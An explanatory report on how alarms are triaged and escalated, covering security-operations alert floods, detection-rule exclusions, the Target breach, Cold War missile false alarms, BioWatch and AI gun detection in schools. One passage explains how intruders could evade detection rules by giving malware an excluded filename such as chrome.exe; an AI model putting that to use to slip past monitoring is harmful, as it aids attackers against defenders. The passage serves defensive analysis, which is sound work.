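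Few alerts ever reach a national agency, and whether an intrusion must be reported usually depends on the harm it does or could do. The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires operators of important services, such as power companies and hospitals, to warn a national authority within 24 hours of learning of a "significant" incident. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. American defence contractors have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about an intrusion that affects sensitive military information. Both deadlines run from when someone discovers the incident, so an alert that nobody reads does not trigger them. What a national agency knows about attacks therefore depends heavily on which alerts first-tier analysts decide to close.

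### What "99% false positives" refers to

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper was a lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false positives at a British firm that monitors its customers' networks. The analyst added that staff "still have to look at them". The researchers interviewed 21 people at seven centres, mostly in Britain, but did not count alarms. Most of the 99% were benign triggers, which are alarms correctly set off by legitimate activity, so the figure is not the error rate of any tool.

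Their separate survey of 20 practitioners produced very different estimates of how many alerts were real. One respondent said one in every 100 alerts investigated was an actual threat, and another said 50 in every 200 were legitimate. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Yet the respondents were almost evenly split on whether intrusion detection systems were inadequate. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, had already reported that the staff they interviewed did not see false positives as a major problem.

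Benign triggers probably explain the apparent contradiction, because an analyst can be tired of alerts about outdated Java software and still think that the tool works.

### One centre's alerts, counted

Yang and colleagues counted 115.6 million network alerts from April 2018 to July 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. A security team of nine protects the centre's network, which has more than 17,000 users. Alerts averaged about 135,000 a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020, by which time the centre had improved its rules and begun to block some attackers automatically.

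With help from two of the centre's analysts, the researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Ndichu and colleagues' figure of 0.01% for the share of true alerts comes from this centre, and it is easy to misread because a single intrusion in November 2021 caused 1,101 of the 1,114 true alerts. Two other attacks caused the remaining 13. Without the November intrusion, the share would have been about one in 1.1 million. An analyst at this centre would therefore have seen no true alerts for months and then about a thousand in one night, rather than a steady one in every 10,000 or so.

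The attacker in that case got into a database server at 3:42 in the morning, through an account with no password. The break-in raised no alert, but alerts began two minutes later, when the attacker started using the server to scan other machines. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11. In about three and a half hours the server had set off 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine over four hours. A burst that large should be easy to spot if someone is watching. Among the attacks for which the centre had recorded the hour, many began at night, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning.

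About 2.7 million of the benign triggers came from outside security firms that were testing the network with the centre's agreement. Another 2.6 million were reports of logging failures, which had nothing to do with attacks. The sorting was imperfect. The most persistent supposed attacker that the centre blocked, active on 573 days, turned out to be a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented.

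The unknown alerts could include attacks that nobody noticed, so 0.01% is a minimum. Of 11 successful attacks that the centre knew of between 2018 and 2022, four set off no relevant network alerts. In those four, the attackers logged in with compromised accounts and did little that a network sensor could detect, so reducing false alarms would not have helped. The centre learned of these attacks from users or other sources.

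The study covers only one research centre, which can't represent all the others. Its network is unusually open to outsiders, and the data leave out alerts from software on individual computers. A ministry with a closed network might see far fewer failed attacks. But the study shows in detail what an alert queue contained, which centres rarely let outsiders see.

### Where industry figures come from

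Averages that look much more precise circulate in the security industry, often from companies that sell a remedy. Corelight, which sells network monitoring products, puts the average at around 10,000 alerts a day per centre. GreyNoise's *Spoiler Alert* says that an analyst wastes 8.4 hours a week on false positives, and explains that the company averaged a few existing reports and did no study of its own. Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams* reports complaints about false alarms from a survey by Vectra, which makes detection tools.

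An average daily alert count would be of little use, even if someone had measured it well, because volumes vary so much. The Illinois centre's daily volume fell by about four-fifths within a few years. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 45% of respondents reported fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while others reported more than 100,000.

Surveys are better evidence of how staff feel. In a 2022 cloud security survey reported by Security Magazine, 62% of respondents said alert fatigue had contributed to people leaving. But results can depend on who responds, since Kokulu and colleagues found that managers and analysts often disagreed about problems in their centres.

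### How centres cope with the volume

After automatic blocking, the Illinois centre still had almost 13,800 alerts a day. If all nine team members worked eight hours every day and did nothing else, they would have 19 seconds for each alert. They could not have investigated each one separately, so many must have gone unread or been only glanced at.

Ndichu and colleagues list some habits that analysts develop under this pressure, such as skimming the queue by severity, relying too heavily on the tool's own scores, and writing suppression rules that cover whole categories of alert. Some employers make this worse by judging analysts on how many alerts they close.

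Skimming alerts by severity is sensible when there are too many to read, but the early steps of an intrusion can look minor. About a month before the November break-in, the attacker scanned the Illinois network on five days. Each scan raised an alert, but none seemed important enough to attract attention among millions of others.

Raising a threshold has a similar drawback. If a centre raises a sensor's limit from 50 to 500 machines contacted per minute, an attacker can scan ten times faster without setting off an alert.

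Many centres also merge related alerts. The Illinois sensor reported a scan of many machines as one alert, which kept the queue shorter but didn't list the machines scanned. Yang and colleagues had to recover the list from connection logs, which raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000. The centre deletes those logs after two years, so nobody could recover the targets of an older attack this way.

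Better rules would prevent some of the false alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research that attributes much of analysts' unnecessary work to unspecific rules, and describes machine-learning tools that sort the resulting alerts as "end of pipe" solutions. But rewriting a rule takes time, and sometimes the log contains nothing that would distinguish an attack from harmless activity. Deleting the rule means giving up on detecting the attack. The easiest fix is usually to add an exclusion, a suppression rule written into the detection rule itself. Cisco describes a team that closed seven incidents as false positives and then recommended narrow exclusions to reduce the noise "without blinding yourself to real exploit attempts".

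### How exclusions build up

*The Exclusion Ratchet* tracks such exclusions over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of about 3,100 detection rules that many organisations use. The researchers used a program to identify which of 8,234 revisions to the rules' logic added or removed exclusions. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 wider.

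The researchers estimate that about 87% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. When maintainers did remove an exclusion, they did so within the first year in three-quarters of cases.

An old exclusion is not necessarily a neglected one, because an exclusion for a backup program remains correct for as long as people use that program. It is more worrying that exclusions were about as likely to still be in place in rules that are the only ones in the collection for a particular attack technique (63 of 71) as in other rules (1,093 of 1,268). No other rule in the collection covers a gap in one of these rules, so maintainers might be expected to revisit their exclusions more often. With only 71 cases, a modest difference between the two groups could have gone undetected.

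The researchers suggest that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises an unwanted alert. The exclusion stops those alerts, so nothing prompts another review. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the pattern of early removals.

An exclusion can hide an attack if an intruder can meet its conditions. Suppose a rule raises an alert when a program copies stored passwords, and a maintainer excludes any program called chrome.exe because the browser does this harmlessly. An intruder can then name a malicious program chrome.exe and set off no alert. If the exclusion instead gives the browser's full location, in a folder that ordinary users can't change, the intruder must first gain administrator rights to put a program there.

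A program without special rights could imitate about 64% of the file names and locations in the exclusions. Imitating another 33% required access to a protected folder. Exclusions that are easy to imitate are often easy to fix. In one revision, a maintainer changed five exclusions that relied on file names alone, including chrome.exe and firefox.exe, replacing three with full locations and removing the other two.

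A temporary exception to an alert rule can stay in place for years. Another rule raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component used to manage backup copies of files, which ransomware often does just before it encrypts a disk. Backup software does it too, so maintainers added exclusions for individual programs. In October 2022 they excluded everything in the two standard folders for installed programs. In a comment in the rule, they ask users to replace those folders with the exact applications that need the exception, but the broad exclusion was still there three and a half years after it was added.

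These findings are about a public collection of rules, which organisations may tighten after downloading. The researchers had no evidence that any attacker had used an exclusion, though they cite an experiment in which Uetz and colleagues found ways around nearly half of a set of widely used detection rules in a real company's network. The counts are also approximate. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, 48 of the 58 detected additions he could classify were real, which would put the true total nearer 1,360 than 1,642.

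Attackers can also read SigmaHQ's rules, so they can look up the blind spots of any organisation that uses the rules unchanged, including some for software the organisation has never installed.

### The Target breach

In late 2013, intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers and up to 70 million other customer records from the American retailer Target. The best-known account, by Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014) in Bloomberg Businessweek, draws on interviews with more than ten former Target employees and eight people who knew about the attack. Six months before the theft, Target had begun installing a $1.6 million detection system from the security company FireEye. On 30 November the intruders uploaded software to move the stolen data out of the network, and FireEye's system detected it. Target's monitoring team in Bangalore saw the alert and passed it to the security centre in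 Minneapolis, which did not react.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) lists other warnings that Target received. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November, and FireEye's system raised more alerts when the intruders updated their software on 2 December. The intruders began moving data out that day and continued for two weeks. The Senate staff worked from press reports and published analyses and took their account of the alerts from the Bloomberg article, so their report does not independently confirm it.

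Target confirmed in a statement published by the Star Tribune that the alerts reached people, but it described the response differently. A spokeswoman said that the team had evaluated the activity and "determined that it did not warrant immediate follow up". On this account, staff looked at a true alert and misjudged it.

It is not known why. The Senate staff note that the alert had the generic name "malware.binary" and suggest that the team might have taken it for a false positive if the system often raised alarms. That is a guess about the team's experience, and none of these accounts reports how many alerts Minneapolis received or how many were false. The spokeswoman mentioned a "vast number of technical events" each week, but most logged events never become alerts.

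The security team had also switched off a function that would have deleted the malware automatically, according to two people who audited the system's role and are cited in Banker & Tradesman's *Target Missed Early Alert Of Credit Card Data Breach*. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most centres avoid such automatic responses because a false alarm could interrupt the business.

The Target case is good evidence that an alert can pass the first stage of triage and fail at the next. The team in Bangalore passed the warning on, but a person in Minneapolis still had to decide that it was worth acting on. People often cite the case as an example of alert fatigue, but it is much weaker evidence of that, because an ordinary error of judgment fits the evidence just as well.

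A prompt response to the first FireEye alerts could have made a large difference. The alerts came before the intruders began sending data out, according to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014). The breach affected cards used from 27 November, three days before the alerts. Target told Congress that it learned of the theft only when the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December. Its investigators then searched the logs and found the alerts.

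## How an alarm climbs from a duty desk to national leaders

Target's staff had two days to act between the first FireEye alerts and the start of the theft, but officers who received a missile warning during the Cold War had only minutes. The American armed forces therefore decided in advance who would discuss a warning at each stage. Two false alarms in June 1980 led the Senate Armed Services Committee to ask two of its members to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes those stages.

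### Three levels of conference

Satellites could detect the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and radars could track the missile minutes later. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts. One belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, and the others were the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. When something looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a conference.

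| Conference | Who took part | What led to it | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | A detection that needed assessing, or a change to a sensor | 3,850, of which 147 concerned a possible threat to North America |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | A judgment that the threat might be real | 4 |
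| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the President | A threat that persisted | 0 |

Duty officers held about four display conferences a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in the first half of 1980. Most were routine, because many things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat that resembles a missile's. Hart and Goldwater described keeping the sensors sensitive enough without swamping the system as a continuing problem. Much like a security analyst, an officer at one of these posts handled a steady stream of alarms, none of which came from a real attack.

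A land-based Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, but one launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner, leaving less time to respond. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom later wondered how he should have used the four or five minutes he thought were left.

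That alarm led to one of the four threat assessment conferences. Another followed a real launch in March 1980, when Soviet submarines fired missiles in a training exercise and the computers calculated that one might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles had come down in the Soviet Far East. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that he had joined within a minute. The President's staff could therefore hear of an alarm at the second level, although the President took part only at the third.

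The military took some steps before any conference. SAC had stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock and relied on getting them off the ground before missiles landed. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) explained to President Carter that this meant raising the bombers' readiness on any missile warning, however unlikely it looked. Crews could start their engines and shut them off again, but only the President could order an attack.

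### False alarms from NORAD's own computers

Nothing in the sky caused the other two threat assessment conferences. On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack written for tests appeared on NORAD's live displays. The simulation was designed to look like a mass Soviet attack, so NORAD's staff could not immediately tell it from a real one.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the response in a memo to Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). An officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, staff at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the display, which showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, did not match the data they received directly from the sensors. The radars and satellites were working normally and had detected no missiles. The conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air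 Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that it was false.

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that by then ten fighters had taken off in response to the alarm, as had the aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their readiness. Brown had an interest in reassuring the President, but his account is probably more reliable because he wrote it within weeks and had the military's records.

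NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the cause is less certain than that.

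The June 1980 alarms came from a fault in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other posts. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens showed no attack, and its staff had no display of the messages they were sending.

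*False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Carter, gives the timings of the false alarm on 3 June 1980. At 2:26 in the morning, screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. In less than two minutes, SAC sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screens also began to show missiles, including 220 that had supposedly landed already.

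Officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts had different numbers. The alarm still rose to the second level, the threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference automatically set off further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Like Hawaii's emergency agency in 2018, the Pentagon seems to have lacked a simple way to call off a false alarm. Soviet observers who saw the aircraft take off could not have known that the conference had been called to end the incident.

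A story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, probably dates from that night. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that a 3 a.m. call about a Soviet attack woke Brzezinski, who was a minute from telephoning the President when he learned that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to June 1980. The hour fits June, but the story is Gates's retelling of what Brzezinski told him. If it is true, the alarm nearly reached the President without a missile attack conference.

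Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. Engineers had added a software change to catch the error, but it didn't work in time, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the test message and gave its staff a display of outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting the crews. That check makes a false alert less likely but uses up some of the time the bombers need to escape.

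Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, thought officials were already complacent about false alarms. The officers had handled the false data well, but Hart and Goldwater asked whether they could have handled a real attack that began while the data was coming in. None of the documents shows that responses had weakened. SAC's crews went to their aircraft on 6 June as they had on 3 June, but they were following a standing order, so their response reveals little about fatigue.

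### False alarms from sunlight and a research rocket

On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflected off high clouds at an unusual angle to Soviet warning satellites, and the system's computers falsely reported one American missile and then four more. The Soviet Union had only recently put the satellite system into service, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker near Moscow, decided that the alarm was false. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and several minutes later the ground radars still showed nothing. The lack of radar detections was only weak evidence at that stage, because the radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors, so it is unclear how far the alarm went, but it does not seem to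 have reached the Soviet leadership.

Petrov was right that the alarm was false, but his main reason, that a real attack would involve many more missiles, would not have helped him recognize every false alarm. The test data at NORAD in 1979 showed the kind of mass attack he would have taken seriously. His distrust of the satellites would also have been dangerous if the missiles had been real. Many people credit him with preventing a nuclear war, and he may have, but nobody knows whether his superiors would have believed the alarm and ordered a launch.

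The alarm of 25 January 1995 began when Russian radar operators detected a rocket that resembled a missile fired from an American submarine. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

This alarm climbed higher than any of the others, reaching President Boris Yeltsin. He activated the briefcase that Russian leaders would use to authorise a nuclear strike, and said the next day that he had used it for the first time. Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes until they could tell that it was heading away from Russia. Analysts disagree about how seriously Yeltsin's advisers took the threat. The radar had correctly detected a rocket, so this was a benign trigger, like the Soviet training launch of March 1980.

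### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

American officers call the main safeguard "dual phenomenology", which means checking a warning with sensors that measure different physical phenomena. A satellite detects heat, while a radar detects solid objects. Sunlight on a cloud can trigger a false alarm from the satellite but not from the radar, so the radar provides an independent check.

The check also has to reach the people making the decision. In 1980, the satellites and the main radar for submarine missiles sent data to all four command posts, so SAC and the Pentagon could see for themselves that nothing had been launched. The other radars, including those that would detect land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD, so the other posts depended for that data on the same computers and lines that had produced the false alarms.

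Checking one sensor against another helps much less when the rocket is real. A satellite and a radar would both have detected the Norwegian launch, and their agreement might have made the alarm more convincing. To rule out an attack, officers needed the rocket's path or the notice Norway had sent.

Confirmation also takes time. Hart and Goldwater expected the radars to pick up land-based missiles several minutes after the satellites did. A 30-minute flight leaves time to wait for the radars, but a missile launched from a submarine might leave hardly any. Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the command that decides whether an attack is under way separate from the one that responds. They had found little formal study of the question, though everyone they asked agreed with them.

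### How likely an accidental war is

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. Brown went further, telling Carter there was "no chance" of an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer data. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials learned too little from these events because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual. A false alarm during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test might have ended worse. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that plans to launch while an attack was still under way had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

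People stopped every one of these alarms, and in June 1980 they had more kinds of evidence than they needed to do so. But four threat assessment conferences are a tiny sample, and all four came in a period without a severe crisis. If each had the same chance of rising to the third level, the fact that none did is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 53%. The true figure was probably far lower, because officers had good reasons for doubting the alarms, but the count alone is not enough to establish that.

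Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler tried to estimate the risk in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013). In their model, a war starts if a false alarm passes every level and leaders launch missiles because they believe it is real. The inputs include how often serious alarms occur, how often they rise to the next level, how often the two countries are in a crisis, and how likely leaders are to launch. The first figures come from American conference records from the late 1970s and early 1980s. The likelihood of a launch has to be estimated by judgment, because no leader has ever launched on a false alarm.

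If a false alarm could start a war in calm times as well as in a crisis, the model's 90% range for the chance of accidental war runs from about 0.02% to 7% a year. Over ten years at a constant rate, the chance is between about 0.2% and about 50%. That range is too wide to tell whether accidental war is a remote danger or one of the most urgent problems in the world, but the model is still useful for comparing safeguards because it shows at which step each one would act.

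### AI in early warning

Automation in nuclear command predates modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could launch missiles semi-automatically if the leadership was out of contact and nuclear weapons were exploding. A few officers in a bunker would still have been involved.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, examines how AI might change nuclear risks. It draws on earlier research and two workshops on how American, Russian and Chinese forces might use AI by about 2035. Software that sorted sensor data faster could give leaders more time to decide, leaving the President with ten minutes instead of five.

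The same report lists reduced decision time as one of the dangers. Whether leaders end up with more or less time depends on how people use the minutes saved. Leaders could use them to wait for data from a second sensor, or the armed forces could plan for a faster response, especially if they believed a rival had done so.

Their other concerns include poor training data, enemies who interfere with the software, and operators who trust it too much or lose the skill to work without it. Training data are a particular problem for missile warning because nobody has ever recorded a mass nuclear attack. Test launches and satellite launches provide many recordings of single rockets, but developers would have to simulate a mass attack. A classifier trained on those simulations might have scored the test data of November 1979 as a near-perfect match for an attack. A single program that combined satellite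 and radar data could also weaken the two-sensor check, because one fault in the program would affect both sources.

Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argue in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that AI outside the warning systems, in conventional forces, could also make nuclear escalation more likely, for example by speeding up decisions.

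The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The American commitment is broader, because "informing" a decision plausibly covers the warning as well as the order. The joint statement would allow a machine to assess an attack as long as a person decided how to respond. A leader with five minutes and a high-confidence computer assessment might add little to the decision, given how readily the students in Skitka's experiment followed an aid that was usually right.

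### BioWatch

An alarm from BioWatch's air samplers starts in a public health laboratory, and there are hours to escalate it. According to GAO, staff collect filters from about 600 samplers, and a laboratory runs one genetic test for each germ on the list. If a test is positive, the laboratory runs several more that look for other parts of the same germ's DNA. If those are positive too, it declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result".

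A local committee of health officials, emergency services and others then decides whether the result means danger. A national conference call usually takes place an hour or two after the local one. Before asking for medicine from the national stockpile, officials may review known threats, order more laboratory work, or try to grow the germ to see whether it is alive. One official said he took an extra hour for his own assessment before any national call.

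The 149 false positives mentioned earlier amount to about one a month nationwide. If the laboratories tested filters at roughly today's rate of 235,000 a year, about one filter in 19,000 gave a false positive.

All of them came from the tests for two germs. Most came from the test for *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularaemia, and experts attribute these to a harmless relative that lives in the environment. Scientists had no reason to look for such relatives until BioWatch started sampling city air. The extra tests were poor at catching this error because they used the same method on the same sample, and the relative shares some of the germ's DNA. The port officer's second scan of radioactive tiles has the same weakness.

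BioWatch adopted a stricter cut-off in 2011 and by the end of 2012 had new tests that could tell the harmful and harmless species apart. It then had no positives through 2014. The changes probably helped, although GAO noted that the number of positives had varied a lot from year to year before and did not test whether the changes explained the drop. New strains keep evolving, so the tests will need further changes.

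The Los Angeles Times reported in 2012 that local officials had never ordered an evacuation or handed out emergency medicine after a BioWatch alarm, which it took as a sign that they lacked confidence in the system. They may have lacked confidence, but they were also right not to act each time, so their record can't show whether they would respond well to a real attack. According to Alabama Public Radio (2015), GAO's chief scientist told the newspaper that health and safety authorities need assurance when the system indicates a possible attack.

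Hesitation after an alarm could lead to more deaths, because the benefit of early detection depends on how quickly officials respond. GAO cites a model of an anthrax attack in which more people die when detection takes two days and distributing medicine takes ten than when detection takes five days and distribution takes two. A faster detector would therefore do little good if officials spent the time it saved deciding whether the alarm was real.

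In 2015, GAO advised the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) not to upgrade BioWatch until the department had established what the existing system could do. DHS's *BioWatch* (2026) gives a much more favourable view, stating that military and national laboratories have independently validated the system, and that early warning could reduce casualties by a third and perhaps halve deaths. Such estimates need care, because GAO found that many earlier ones assumed BioWatch would detect the attack.

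DHS says a confirmed result takes 8 to 12 hours, while GAO says 12 to 36. Much of the difference arises because DHS starts counting when the filter is collected, and a germ may already have been on it for up to 24 hours. DHS now states that a detection does not mean a terrorist attack has happened or that the public is at risk. That wording should prevent overreaction, but it also leaves the hardest part of the decision to local officials.

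BioWatch still operates every day in more than 30 metropolitan areas and costs about $89 million a year. HSToday reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former officials, considers it inadequate and wants it replaced. The commission's report describes a hypothetical anthrax attack on World Cup matches that the detectors miss and that kills more than 46,000 people. The scenario shows the harm a missed attack might cause, but it isn't evidence of how likely a miss is.

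Replacing BioWatch has proved difficult. DHS cancelled an automated version in 2014, and GAO's *Biodefense* describes another attempt whose sensors could not tell pollen or dust from dangerous germs. *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (Camden, 2026) reports that the department opened a prize competition in September 2026 for AI algorithms that detect and identify biological threats. Entrants can use real samples to learn what harmless city air looks like, but they will probably have to use simulations and harmless stand-ins to represent an attack on a city, as BioWatch's testers did.

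## How automated flags about people reach the police

Officials have hours to discuss a BioWatch alarm, but when software flags a person as dangerous, armed police may arrive within minutes. The people who decide whether to send them often have only a picture or some messages to judge from. Two such systems are already widely used: software that checks camera footage for guns, especially in American schools, and software that searches chatbot conversations for users who may be planning violence.

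### From a school camera to the police

Gun-detection software scans video from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like firearms. SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* cites a May 2026 survey in which roughly a quarter of American school districts used AI to monitor their cameras for weapons or fights.

Omnilert, a Virginia company, supplies the software in Baltimore County, Maryland. When an object's score passes a threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and either discard or forward it. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), safety staff in the school system's central office should then validate or cancel the alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and some other staff receive the same messages, but only for information.

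On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School after football practice. It put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to a lawsuit by Allen and three friends described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). Omnilert's staff looked at the image and forwarded it, and the alert went out at 7:04. By 7:06, two school safety managers and a police official who works with the schools had judged it harmless and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. That officer called the local precinct because school hours were over, and the first officer arrived at 7:23.

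Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, gives the students' account of the police response. Eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no weapon.

Omnilert's reviewers had made a mistake, and the school system's reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the principal did not see the cancellation in time. The Banner reports that, according to Maryland's Inspector General for Education, the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, and the cancellation notice is easy to miss when zooming in on a phone. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

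The police department also had the correct information. One of its officials had helped cancel the alert, and ten of the 15 people who received it worked for the department. But the officers sent to the school had not seen the cancellation and were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The inspector general warned that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Hawaii's emergency agency had similar trouble withdrawing its false missile alert in 2018.

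The inspector general found no sign that the software was biased, because it detects objects, not race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white. That question is about the principal's decision, so it can't be answered by testing the detector.

### The clarinet

On 9 December 2025, software from ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, flagged someone in a corridor at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that the company's analysts, recruited from the military and the police, review such images before sending an alert. They sent one for this image, and the school went into lockdown. An officer was already searching classrooms when dispatchers looked at the image more closely and said that the apparent rifle might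 be a musical instrument. The officer found a pupil hiding in the band room with a clarinet.

According to the police report described in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), the pupil was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day and held the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. Many people would probably have made the same mistake from that picture.

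ZeroEyes does not accept that it was a mistake. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder, told The Washington Post that sending the police was better than not sending them, and that school officials want an alert if the analyst has "a fraction of a doubt". The district's superintendent also maintained that the system had worked as intended. But Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that a reviewer who hears that a computer has seen a gun, and that seconds may matter, will tend to call the object a gun. Skitka's students showed the same tendency to follow a machine's advice. The analyst also has an incentive to raise the alarm, since a needless lockdown is much easier to defend than a missed shooter.

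ZeroEyes advertises that it can send an alert in as little as three to five seconds. That speed could save lives if the gun is real, but it leaves almost no time for the kind of closer look that showed a suspected gun was a clarinet.

### What the gun-detection companies publish

The best figures come from the inspector general. Matthews reports that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged in Baltimore County, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same flags, fewer than one in 2,500 flags required a call.

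The students' lawsuit treats this as a false positive rate above 99%, which the data don't fully support. Some of the alerts showed replica guns, and others showed objects that were worth checking. An alert for a replica is a benign trigger, because the software recognised the shape correctly, whereas the Doritos alert was a mistake. The published figures don't separate benign triggers from mistakes, and they leave out guns that the cameras missed.

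Omnilert's software missed the gun in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The company told Undark that the gunman had not shown the weapon in view of any camera running the software (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). He fired ten shots in 17 seconds, so even an alert at the first shot would have come too late for the police to stop him. The district then installed a similar system in all its schools, and by March 2026 it had found at least six guns, according to SecurityInfoWatch. These systems do find real weapons, but six detections can't show what share they find.

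ZeroEyes reports more than 1,000 detections. Its website calls them dispatches of "actual weapons", but a spokesperson told Undark that the total covered "fake and real guns". According to the website, the software puts detection ahead of avoiding false positives because analysts remove those later. That division of work is sensible, but it means that schools most need to know the analysts' error rate, which ZeroEyes does not give. Another ZeroEyes page promises that human verification "ensures zero false positives". That claim holds only if the alert about a clarinet that looked like a rifle doesn't count as a false positive. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the district pays $250,000 for the service and gave no figures on confirmed threats when reporters asked.

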